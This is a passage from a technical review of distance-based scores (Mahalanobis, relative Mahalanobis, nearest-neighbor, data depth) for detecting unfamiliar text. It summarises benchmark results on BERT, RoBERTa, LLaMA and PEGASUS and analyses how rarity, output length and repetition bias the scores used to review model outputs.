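In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the fit would exclude most of the extreme texts and estimate a variance near 1 after a correction for trimming. A shift of 3 would again add about 9 to an unfamiliar text's score, rather than 4.5. But the amount added for a typical text from the extreme 1% would also double, from about 50 to about 100, so unusual familiar texts would look even more novel. This is a serious drawback if the reference set contains rare but legitimate kinds of output. The subset must also contain more texts than there are dimensions, so a team with too few texts would have to reduce the dimension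 first.

#### Data depth

Another approach drops the Gaussian and measures how central an embedding is by counting. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, used a version called integrated rank-weighted depth. Draw a random direction and project the reference embeddings and the new one onto it. Find the share of reference embeddings on each side of the new one and keep the smaller share. The depth is the average over many random directions:

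D(z) = the average over u of min{Fᵤ(z), 1 − Fᵤ(z)},

where Fᵤ(z) is the share of reference embeddings that lie no further along direction u than z does. If 30 of 1,000 reference embeddings lie beyond the new one in some direction, that direction contributes 0.03. An embedding near the center has a depth close to 0.5, and one that lies outside the reference set in every direction drawn has a depth of 0. Low depth therefore means high novelty.

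Because only the order along each direction matters, an extreme reference embedding has no more influence than a moderately high one. The method needs no inverse matrix, and the computation grows linearly with the number of dimensions rather than cubically. However, a text just outside the reference set and one far away can both have a depth of 0.

Depth is also poor at detecting a shift in a single entry. With 768 entries of variance 1, a shift of 10 in one entry moves the text by only about 0.36 standard deviations along a typical random direction. The same shift would raise the Mahalanobis score by 100, about two and a half times its standard deviation for familiar texts. Depth does not solve the problem of several clusters either, because a text between two clusters is central and has a high depth. Colombo and colleagues avoided this by computing the depth within the class the model predicted.

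Colombo and colleagues tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa as text classifiers on four familiar datasets, with several training runs and stages of training for each. When both scores used only the last layer, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.938 and depth had 0.926, a small gap compared with the standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 across configurations. Depth did better when the scores used all layers. With the layers' hidden states concatenated, its AUROC was 0.961, compared with 0.904 for the Mahalanobis score. With the hidden states averaged, depth reached 0.970, while the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.812, possibly because averaged layers are further from Gaussian. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse for nearly every combination of score and model, although the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting.

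## Which score best recognizes text from an unfamiliar source?

No score is best in every test. On classification tasks, the Mahalanobis score does better in some tests and the nearest-neighbor distance in others, often by small margins. The model's training and the choice of embedding can matter more than which score is used. On generated text, Ren and colleagues (2022) compared all three scores, and the relative Mahalanobis score did best on all five unfamiliar sources of summaries.

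### Requests and news topics

Early tests on text often used requests to chatbots and voice assistants, because these systems must recognize requests they do not support. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three such datasets and compared the Mahalanobis score with the classifier's highest class probability, averaging the results over ten runs.

| Familiar requests | Training requests | AUROC, class probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, class probability | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
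|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 30,000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| SNIPS | 13,000 before the split | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.182 | 0.112 |

SNIPS has only seven kinds of request and no unfamiliar ones, so Podolskiy and colleagues withheld some kinds to use as unfamiliar requests. The results varied a lot depending on which kinds they withheld.

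The Mahalanobis score needs good embeddings. With a small convolutional network in place of RoBERTa, it scored 0.871 on SNIPS, below the class probability's 0.937. Dividing by variance also mattered, since plain Euclidean distance did far worse than the Mahalanobis score on the same embeddings.

Many of the remaining errors involved requests that were close in meaning to a known class. CLINC150 has a class for sending text messages, and a request to read one was wrongly scored as familiar. A question about an actress's age was also confused with questions about the assistant's age. Some errors came from the labels, such as a request for the day's weather forecast that was labeled unfamiliar although weather is a known class.

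After fine-tuning, the unfamiliar CLINC150 requests had unusually large Mahalanobis terms in the low-variance directions beyond the 150th (the dataset has 150 classes). Subtracting the distance to a pooled background would cancel most of the evidence from these directions. Yet the relative score did almost as well as the Mahalanobis score on a fine-tuned BERT in the 2021 tests, so the directions that separate the classes probably also carry some of the signal.

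In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared the nearest-neighbor distance with seven other methods on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. The nearest-neighbor distance ranked first or second by AUROC in all 20 tests, and only ViM, which combines the embedding with the classifier's outputs, ever beat it. The benchmark included neither Mahalanobis score, so it does not show how they compare with the nearest-neighbor distance.

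In one group of tests, the familiar texts were about 66,000 HuffPost headlines on seven topics.

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC, class probability | AUROC, nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines on ten other topics | 0.742 | 0.801 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.929 |
| Yelp customer reviews | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| Text in languages other than English | 0.951 | 0.996 |
| Random words from the familiar headlines | 0.590 | 0.676 |

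The random-word texts are nonsense, but they use the vocabulary of the familiar headlines, and the nearest-neighbor distance detected them poorly. Baran and colleagues conclude that such models still treat a text much like an unordered bag of words. An incoherent model output made of ordinary words may therefore score as familiar.

The nearest-neighbor distance outperformed the class probability most when the unfamiliar texts belonged to the same classes as the familiar ones but covered a different subject. For a classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC for detecting Yelp reviews was 0.975 with the nearest-neighbor distance and 0.760 with the class probability. A restaurant review can be clearly positive, so the classifier can give it a high class probability even though the subject is unfamiliar.

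### How fine-tuning changes the result

Two studies tested the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbor distance on the same embeddings, before and after fine-tuning. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa and represented each text by the next-to-last layer's hidden state for a marker token at the start of the text. They fine-tuned the model for ten epochs.

Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, used the final hidden state of a similar marker in BERT. Their familiar texts were HuffPost articles on politics and entertainment. They fine-tuned BERT on 30,000 articles for three epochs but computed both distances from only 1,000 other articles, using k = 5 for the nearest-neighbor distance.

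The table gives AUROCs before and after ordinary classifier training.

| Model | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis, before → after | Nearest neighbor, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | RTE, a set of sentence pairs for testing inference | 1.000 → 0.945 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| RoBERTa | Long film reviews | Short film-review sentences | 0.996 → 0.893 | 0.967 → 0.865 |
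| RoBERTa | HuffPost, some topics | HuffPost, other topics | 0.550 → 0.877 | 0.816 → 0.925 |
| BERT | HuffPost, politics and entertainment | Long film reviews | 0.799 → 0.814 | 0.680 → 0.771 |
| BERT | HuffPost, politics and entertainment | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.897 → 0.949 | 0.875 → 0.947 |
| BERT | HuffPost, politics and entertainment | HuffPost, business | 0.638 → 0.885 | 0.580 → 0.884 |

Fine-tuning RoBERTa made it harder to detect text from another source but easier to detect new topics from the same source. Before fine-tuning, both scores had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven datasets that Uppaal and colleagues compared with newsgroup posts, and about 0.99 on the seventh, which contained long film reviews.

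They attribute the pattern to the way fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed the newsgroup posts in a single tight cluster, well away from texts from other sources. One epoch of fine-tuning split this cluster into one group per topic, raising the average angle between topic means from 1.5 to 91 degrees. Texts from other sources then fell between these groups, closer to familiar texts than before.

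New HuffPost topics, by contrast, start out in the same cluster as the familiar ones. Before fine-tuning, the class means were only 3.1 degrees apart on average, so the Mahalanobis score was nearly the same as the distance to a single center. This is a likely reason for its AUROC of 0.550. The nearest-neighbor distance could still use local differences within the cluster and reached 0.816. Fine-tuning moved the class means about 89 degrees apart, and both scores improved.

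Longer fine-tuning can also make detection worse. In one version of the RoBERTa test with RTE, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.955 after one epoch and 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early if the same model has to classify texts and detect unfamiliar ones. An operator could also compute the score with a model that has not been fine-tuned and do the task with one that has, although this means running two models.

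A model that has not been fine-tuned is not always a good detector, however. Before fine-tuning, BERT detected film reviews with an AUROC of only 0.799 or 0.680, depending on the score. BERT's developers caution that the marker's hidden state does not represent a sentence well without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not clearly help, because it raised the AUROCs but worsened the FPR95, from 0.704 to 0.852 for the Mahalanobis score and from 0.875 to 0.916 for the nearest-neighbor distance.

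The Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in nine of the 12 comparisons in the table, although two of those leads were 0.002 or less. It performed well on BERT even though 1,000 articles are a small sample for estimating a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. The nearest-neighbor distance did clearly better on the RoBERTa test with new HuffPost topics, the only test of its kind with that model.

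### When a far source looks near

Pollano and colleagues classed the film reviews as far from HuffPost news and the CNN and Daily Mail articles as near. With BERT's embeddings, however, both scores detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles more easily than the reviews, which suggests the reverse order. The reference set included entertainment news, and the reviews that scored as most familiar were closest to articles about films. For example, a review that praised Catherine Zeta-Jones's looks was closest to an article about the film *Erin Brockovich*.

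Pollano and colleagues also tried a different way of turning a text into a vector. BERT has 144 attention heads, components that each compute how strongly every token draws on every other token. They converted these weights into a vector in four steps:

1. For each head, treat the tokens as points, and place two tokens close together if at least one draws strongly on the other.
2. Connect the points in order of distance, starting with the closest.
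3. Record the distances at which separate groups of points merge and at which loops and higher-dimensional holes appear and fill in.
4. Summarize this record in 12 numbers per head and join the numbers from all heads into one vector.

They then applied the same two distances to these vectors. The table compares the Mahalanobis AUROCs, all without fine-tuning.

| Unfamiliar text | Marker's hidden state | Attention-based vector |
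|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.799 | 0.940 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.897 | 0.563 |
| HuffPost, business | 0.638 | 0.543 |

The attention-based vectors reflect sentence structure more than subject. The reviews they identified most clearly as unfamiliar had unusual forms, such as long runs of dots or a list of reactions separated by asterisks. They barely distinguished the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the HuffPost texts, which were similar in structure and length.

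Changing the vector had a larger effect here than changing the distance. On the film reviews, switching to the attention-based vector raised the nearest-neighbor AUROC by 0.26, while switching from the nearest-neighbor distance to the Mahalanobis score on the original embedding raised AUROC by 0.12. Detecting unusual formatting and detecting unusual subjects may therefore require different embeddings.

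### Decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa process a whole text at once and do not generate text, whereas most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of decoders that Meta released in 2023, in four sizes and without fine-tuning. For their near-OOD tests, they used banking and travel requests from CLINC150, treating half of the classes in each domain as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar.

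They compared the Mahalanobis score with cosine distance, which is usually one minus the cosine similarity to the most similar reference text. In this form, cosine distance ranks texts the same way as the nearest-neighbor distance with k = 1, so their results give some indication of how nearest neighbors would perform on decoders.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
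|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

The Mahalanobis score had a slightly higher AUROC than cosine distance on the two smaller models and a slightly lower one on the two larger models. The two scores differed more in FPR95. On travel requests, LLaMA-13B had an FPR95 of 0.485 with the Mahalanobis score and 0.730 with cosine distance. LLaMA-65B had 0.182 with the Mahalanobis score and 0.076 with cosine distance.

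Both distances were much better than the model's highest class probability, which had AUROCs between 0.584 and 0.823 on these tests. On far-OOD text, both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size, so those tests cannot show which distance is better.

Liu and colleagues computed the scores from CLINC150's validation set, which has about 20 requests per class. Half of one domain's classes therefore provide far fewer requests than the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-7B's embeddings. If the covariance matrix came from these requests alone, it had no inverse, and the Mahalanobis score could use only a small part of the embedding space. The score still performed about as well as cosine distance, which is encouraging for teams with few reference texts.

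The Mahalanobis score failed when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with only one film-review sentence per class. Its AUROC was 0.5 and its FPR95 was 1, while cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.954. The Mahalanobis score probably failed because the mean of a class with one example is that example. All deviations from the mean are then zero, and a pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix would give every text a score of 0.

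Liu and colleagues argue that cosine distance works well because LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic, meaning they spread evenly over directions, while BERT's are not. Parupudi's 2026 measurements suggest that the embeddings of other plain decoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are not isotropic. The two studies examined different models, so they do not strictly conflict. But good detection with cosine distance is weak evidence of isotropy, because a large entry that is constant across embeddings makes them less isotropic while barely changing which texts are closest.

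A fine-tuned decoder can also score text without a distance. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) does this for Llama and Mistral models, using the ratio between the probabilities that a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning. Like the relative Mahalanobis score, this ratio measures familiarity against a broader background, but it doesn't require fitting a Gaussian.

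Decoders have changed a great deal since 2023, and operators now mostly use models that have been further trained extensively to follow instructions. The LLaMA results are therefore a poor guide to which distance will work better on a newer model, but they are a reason to test both on the model in use.

### All three scores on generated summaries

The classification tests all score human-written text. The experiment in which Ren and colleagues scored generated summaries is more relevant to a reviewer of model outputs. Their BBC summarizer was PEGASUS, a transformer with separate parts for reading the article and writing the summary, and they fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 examples.

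Their near-OOD sources were CNN and Daily Mail articles and Newsroom, a collection from 38 news publishers. The far-OOD sources were personal stories from Reddit, forum conversations and chats. The table gives the AUROC of each score when applied to the model's summaries.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum conversations | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
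| Nearest neighbor, k = 1,000 | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Relative Mahalanobis was the best of the three distance scores on every source, followed by Mahalanobis and then nearest neighbor. The logistic regression, which learns to separate the XSum embeddings from the C4 embeddings, did better than all three on four of the five sources. One possible reason is that C4 contains news pages from other publishers, so the classifier may have seen text much like the near-OOD articles. However, its scores hardly distinguish near sources from far ones.

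Methods that take more computation did not help on the near sources. Ren and colleagues ran the summarizer ten times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the perplexities, which gave an AUROC of 0.497 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, about the same as chance. A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary scored 0.440.

The comparison probably understates how well nearest-neighbor distance can perform. Ren and colleagues did not tune k, because that would have required a separate validation set. They used k = 1,000, the value Sun and colleagues chose for the much larger ImageNet. If Ren and colleagues searched the same 10,000 examples they used to fit the Gaussians, k was 10% of the reference set, compared with at most 0.4% in Sun and colleagues' tests.

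The scores ranked differently on the input articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the nearest-neighbor distance had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.828 for the relative Mahalanobis score and 0.651 for the Mahalanobis score. On the other four sources, the nearest-neighbor distance had a lower AUROC than both other scores.

Subtracting the background distance helped most where the Mahalanobis score was weak. On CNN and Daily Mail, it added 0.177 to the AUROC for input articles but 0.014 for the model's summaries. For that source, scoring the summary instead of the article mattered more than the subtraction. These results all come from one encoder-decoder summarizer. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models too, but did not test it.

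### Translation and the legal text

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with their English–French translator, fitting each Gaussian to 100,000 sentence pairs. The nine unfamiliar sources included news, medical documents, the Koran, software text, film subtitles and Reddit comments. They did not include the nearest-neighbor distance in this part of the study.

On eight of the nine sources, the relative score's AUROC averaged 0.90 for input sentences and 0.89 for translations, compared with 0.71 and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis score. This gain was larger than in summarization, perhaps because single sentences from different sources differ less than whole documents do.

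The ninth source was legal text. The relative score had an AUROC of 0.389 on the inputs and 0.355 on the translations, so legal sentences usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the translator's own source. The Mahalanobis score (0.511 and 0.482) and logistic regression (0.485 and 0.507) were both close to chance.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the legal text's surface similarity to the translator's training data might contribute to the low AUROCs. They took 1,000 examples from each test set and measured what share of the distinct words also occurred in a sample of the training data. The share was 48.8% for legal text, the highest of all the test sets, and 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. Over sequences of one to four words, the legal text had more overlap than any other unfamiliar source, but slightly less than the held-out sentences.

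Shared vocabulary can explain why the scores failed to flag legal text, but it explains less well why the relative score fell so far below chance when the Mahalanobis score did not. The relative score also depends on how unusual a text is for the background data. When Ren and colleagues replaced that data with sentences from C4, the relative score's AUROC on legal text fell further, to 0.269 on the inputs and 0.259 on the translations. Legal sentences may be rarer on the web than in the translator's training data, in which case a likelihood ratio should make them look familiar.

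On that reading, the mistake is partly in the label. Ren and colleagues counted the legal text as out-of-distribution because it came from a separate collection, but the translator scored higher on it than on any other test set under BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. An operator who treats every new source as unfamiliar would have sent these sentences to a reviewer, while the relative score would have let most of them through.

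## How do the scores treat rare, short and long outputs?

Detection tests compare one source of text with another. In daily use, most of the outputs a team checks come from one system doing legitimate work, but they vary widely in length and some kinds are much rarer than others. Rarity and length both change a distance score even when nothing is wrong with the text.

### Why many legitimate outputs are rare

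A support assistant may answer thousands of questions about passwords and deliveries, but only one in Welsh about a customs form. Its outputs are long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of text are common and many are rare. Long-tailed outputs are a different problem from heavy-tailed features.

No reference set of practical size covers every rare kind of output. Suppose requests come in 10,000 kinds, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, but applying it to requests is an assumption. The ten most common kinds would account for 30% of all outputs. With 1,000 randomly chosen reference texts, about 41% of new outputs would belong to kinds missing from the reference set. With 10,000 reference texts, 18% still would.

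### A rare group inside a fitted Gaussian

Take the Mahalanobis score without class labels, and suppose that most reference embeddings have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction. A rare but legitimate group, such as the answers in Welsh, has the same variance but a mean of 10. If the group makes up a share π of the reference set, the fitted mean is 10π and the fitted variance is 1 + 100π(1 − π), because the gap between the two groups adds to the variance. The center of the rare group then adds

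100(1 − π)² / [1 + 100π(1 − π)]

to the score. The last column of the table uses the theoretical threshold of 834 for 768 dimensions, which flags 5% of texts from the fitted Gaussian.

| Group's share of the reference set | Fitted variance | Added to the score | Share of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 91 | 71% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 49 | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 | 7% |

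The scores of familiar texts have a standard deviation of about 39. A group left out of the fit scores two and a half standard deviations above their mean, but a group that makes up a tenth of the reference set scores only a fifth of a standard deviation above it. Moving that group farther away hardly raises its score, because a group's distance can add at most (1 − π)/π, where π is its share of the reference set. That limit is 99 for a share of 1% and 9 for 10%.

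A long tail consists of many such groups, each small even if the tail as a whole is large. Suppose 100 groups each make up 0.1% of the reference set, and each lies 10 units out in its own direction. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts would flag about 43% of the texts in these groups and 0.8% of the common ones. The tail would make up 10% of the outputs and about 86% of the false alarms.

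Including a rare group in the fit increases the variance in that direction, which also hides real anomalies there. If the group makes up 10% of the reference texts, a faulty output at −10, where there are no reference texts, adds 12 to the score instead of 100. A faulty output at 20, twice as far out as the group, adds 36 instead of 400.

#### Rare groups with their own label

If the rare group has a class label, its members are close to their own class mean, so the problem above disappears. A few examples are enough to estimate that mean, but not a separate covariance matrix for the class.

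Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) measured the effect in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, using image classifiers they trained on many examples of some CIFAR classes and few of others. The table gives average AUROCs for a plain classifier with a correction for class frequency.

| Score | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 0.465 | 0.504 |
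| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.454 | 0.548 |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 0.777 | 0.720 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
| Energy score, which uses no distance | 0.851 | 0.734 |

Sharing the covariance helped little without also scaling the embeddings. The paper attributes this to embedding length, since the rarest classes had embeddings 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of the common classes in the classifiers it plotted. The best version is essentially Mahalanobis++ with a small constant added to every variance. On a harder test with held-out ImageNet classes, it raised the result for the same kind of classifier only from 0.529 to 0.635.

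These results apply only partly to text. The classifiers had few training examples of the rare classes, whereas a language model may have been trained on plenty of text about a topic that is rare in a team's reference set. The AUROCs also pool all familiar images, so they don't show how often the detector flagged images from the rare classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) does report that existing methods perform worse on rare image classes.

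### Rare groups among nearest neighbors

Suppose that ten of 10,000 reference texts belong to a rare group. A new text from that group has its five nearest neighbors inside the group, so it looks familiar at k = 5. At k = 50, at least 40 of its neighbors are other kinds of text, so the score measures its distance to them and the text looks novel. A group needs at least k members for its new texts to look familiar. Sun and colleagues got their best results on images with k set to a share of the reference set that would be 10 to 40 texts here.

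The number of examples a group has in the reference set also varies by chance. A type of output that makes up 0.1% of all outputs has ten examples on average in a random reference set of 10,000, but it has fewer than ten in about 46% of such sets and fewer than five in about 3%. k should therefore be well below the expected size of the smallest group that should count as familiar. However, no choice of k can separate ten correct Welsh answers from ten copies of a faulty answer that a reviewer approved by mistake.

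Some rare texts lie in a sparse region rather than in a tight group. By the density formula, the radius to the k-th neighbor in a region 100 times sparser is 1.58 times as large if the intrinsic dimension b is 10 and 1.05 times as large if b is 100. Even the 5% increase is large compared with the random variation of the radius, which is about 1/(b√k), or 0.3% for b = 100 and k = 10. In theory, then, a text from the sparse region has a larger distance than nearly all texts from the dense one, but in practice other differences between texts, such as length, could easily change the distance by more than 5%.

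### A background with the same tail

The relative Mahalanobis score can offset an output's rarity only if such outputs are also rare in the background data. In the earlier example, a group with a 0.1% share of the reference set was centered 10 units out. We now assume that most background texts also have mean 0 and variance 1 in that direction.

| Group's share of the background | Mahalanobis part | Subtracted | Added to the relative score |
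|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 100 | −9 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 1% | 91 | 49 | 41 |
| 10% | 91 | 8 | 83 |

A report on a curling match may be equally rare in BBC news and on the web, and then its rarity cancels out. A recipe is rare in BBC news but common on the web, so it keeps most of its score.

A background drawn from public web pages may lack some of a team's legitimate formats, such as internal incident logs. If these logs make up 1% of the reference set, they add 49 − 100 = −51 to the relative Mahalanobis score, where 49 is the squared distance to the reference set and 100 the squared distance to the background. They therefore look more familiar than the common texts. This is harmless for the logs, but a faulty output equally far out in the opposite direction gets about −49, so it looks familiar too.

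A group missing from both the reference set and the background adds 100 − 100 = 0 to the relative Mahalanobis score. If a new kind of failure forms such a group, it can therefore look ordinary, even though the Mahalanobis score alone would have flagged it.

### Short answers against long references

The length of a text affects its score because an embedding is an average. Suppose that the hidden states of an answer's tokens are independent draws from one distribution with covariance S. The average of L of them has covariance S/L, so short answers scatter more widely than long ones. If the operator fits the Gaussian to 200-token answers, the fitted covariance is S/200, and a new answer with L tokens has an expected score of

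trace[(S/200)⁻¹ (S/L)] = 200d/L.

A 50-token answer would average four times d, or 3,072 in 768 dimensions. An 800-token answer would average 192 and look extremely familiar regardless of its content. Small differences in length also matter. A 180-token answer would average 853, and the 85 points above the benchmark of 768 are nearly as many as a rare group adds when the fit leaves it out.

The Mahalanobis score still depends on length when the reference set mixes lengths. If half the reference answers have 50 tokens and half have 200, the fitted covariance is S/80, and the squared distance averages 1,229 for the short answers and 307 for the long ones.

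The same calculation applies to the nearest-neighbor distance before scaling. The expected squared distance between two averages is proportional to the sum of 1/L for the two texts. Compared with the distance between two 200-token answers, the distance from a 50-token answer to a 200-token answer is about 1.58 times as large, and the distance between two 50-token answers is twice as large. Adding short answers to the reference set would therefore not bring new short answers closer.

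The effect cancels in the relative score if the reference and background texts have the same length. If the background texts have 800 tokens, the effect reverses. A 50-token answer averages 4d − 16d = −12d and a 200-token answer averages d − 4d = −3d, so the shorter answer looks more familiar.

#### Why the real effect is weaker

Hidden states within a text are not independent. But correlation between neighboring tokens alone would leave the ratio between the scores of short and long answers near four, because it reduces the effective number of tokens by the same factor in both.

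A component that all of a text's tokens share, such as its topic or style, weakens the effect, because it differs between documents and does not shrink when more tokens are averaged. If this component accounts for a share ρ of the variance of individual hidden states, the variance of the average over L tokens is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/L. The table gives the expected score of a 50-token answer when the fit uses 200-token answers, assuming the same ρ in all 768 directions.

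| Shared part of the variance, ρ | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 0.01 | 1,531 |
| 0.1 | 867 |
| 0.3 | 795 |

At ρ = 0.1, the short answer's variance is only 13% too large in each direction, but over 768 directions this adds 99 to the score.

### What experiments show about length

These figures are calculations, and the available measurements are of cosine similarity rather than the Mahalanobis score. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length.

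| Embedding model | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, averaged hidden states | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE, trained for similarity | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet, trained for similarity | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | |

With DeBERTa, the gap between the average similarity and 1 shrank threefold, from 0.096 to 0.032. If the tokens were independent, it would have shrunk about fifteenfold. In the model above, a threefold change corresponds to ρ of about 0.04, which would give a 50-token answer an expected score of about 1.3d against 200-token references. This estimate is rough because cosine similarity depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, while the Mahalanobis score weights all directions equally.

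The results also differ a lot between embedding models. Averaged hidden states from a plain language model probably behave more like DeBERTa's embeddings, since DeBERTa was not trained for similarity either.

Length also shifted the average embedding. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean, comments cut to 10 words had an average similarity of 0.337 and those cut to 150 words had 0.321, compared with 0.026 at 40 words. Very short and very long texts therefore occupy their own regions. If the reference set covers all lengths, the fitted variance accounts for much of this shift. A shift proportional to length then adds at most z² to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a text z standard deviations from the average length, so at most 9 for a text three standard deviations shorter than average. This limit doesn't apply if the reference set has no short texts.

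Two other results don't test whether short answers score higher, though they seem to suggest that length matters little. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no embedding entry that correlated strongly with text length over 4,410 examples. However, averaging over fewer tokens increases an entry's spread, while a correlation detects a shift in its average. On a set of answers with widely varying lengths, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found no recurring dependence on length in how well its 46 estimators detected hallucinations.

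In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) correct length bias in scores based on token probabilities. They fit a regression that predicts the score from the output's length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. They found length bias even in scores that already adjusted for length. The same correction could work for a distance score, although the calculation above suggests regressing on 1/L instead of L.

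### Repetition and odd passages

A language model sometimes gets stuck repeating one phrase. If a 200-token answer repeats a five-token phrase and the repeated tokens have identical hidden states, its average hidden state varies as much as that of a five-token text. With ρ = 0.1, its expected score against normal 200-token answers would be about 2,060, even if every word is ordinary. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion, which they did not test separately, that repetitive summaries score high. In a real model, however, hidden states depend on context, so they differ between repetitions of the same token.

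Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, repeated human-written sentences up to ten times and embedded the results. On scientific abstracts, repetition moved the embeddings only slightly closer together, while joining each sentence to nine random ones moved them together about three times as much. This supports the calculation, since repetition adds tokens but little new information. Among the repeated texts, the nearest neighbor of an original sentence was almost always its own repetition.

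A nearest-neighbor score may miss output that keeps repeating a familiar sentence if the reference set contains similar sentences without the repetition. The experiment used models trained to produce embeddings and did not test output from a language model stuck in a loop.

Scaling embeddings to unit length can also discard evidence of repetition. Gao and colleagues show that the average of k sentence vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 1 − C(k − 1)/k, where C is the average cosine distance between them. The average vector has length 0.74 for ten varied sentences with C = 0.5 and length 1 for ten copies of one sentence, but scaling makes both lengths 1.

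Averaging also hides strange passages in long outputs. A strange passage that makes up a tenth of an answer adds only a hundredth as much to the Mahalanobis score as it would if the whole answer were like it.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an example in which averaging removes all difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every average is close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups. Their method replaces the plain average with several weighted ones, each emphasizing tokens that point in a particular direction, and learns the weights from familiar texts.

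They tested it on a PEGASUS summarizer trained on BBC articles, like the one Ren and colleagues used. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar sources.

| Score | Input articles | Generated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, plain average | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Nearest neighbor, plain average | 0.804 | 0.885 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 |

On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.627 for the Mahalanobis score, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.944. One difference is that Hofmann and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to model-generated summaries, while Ren and colleagues used human-written ones. If that explains the gap, a team that uses approved model outputs as its reference set should expect the lower figure.

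## Does a large distance mean that an output is wrong or harmful?

The detection tests measure how well a score identifies a text's source, but a reviewer needs to know whether an output is bad. A score can do well at one task and badly at the other. Ren and colleagues used a model to check summaries against their articles. It was worse than chance at recognizing CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but within the BBC material its scores agreed with human ratings better than perplexity or any distance did (τ = 0.337).

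### Quality within one source and across sources

Ren and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary and took the median. They used 100 summaries from each of four sources: BBC news, CNN and Daily Mail, Reddit stories, and chats. Low novelty was associated with high ratings when the four sources were pooled (τ = 0.385), but hardly at all within the BBC summaries (τ = 0.053). With only 100 summaries, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.07 by chance, so the BBC figure is indistinguishable from zero.

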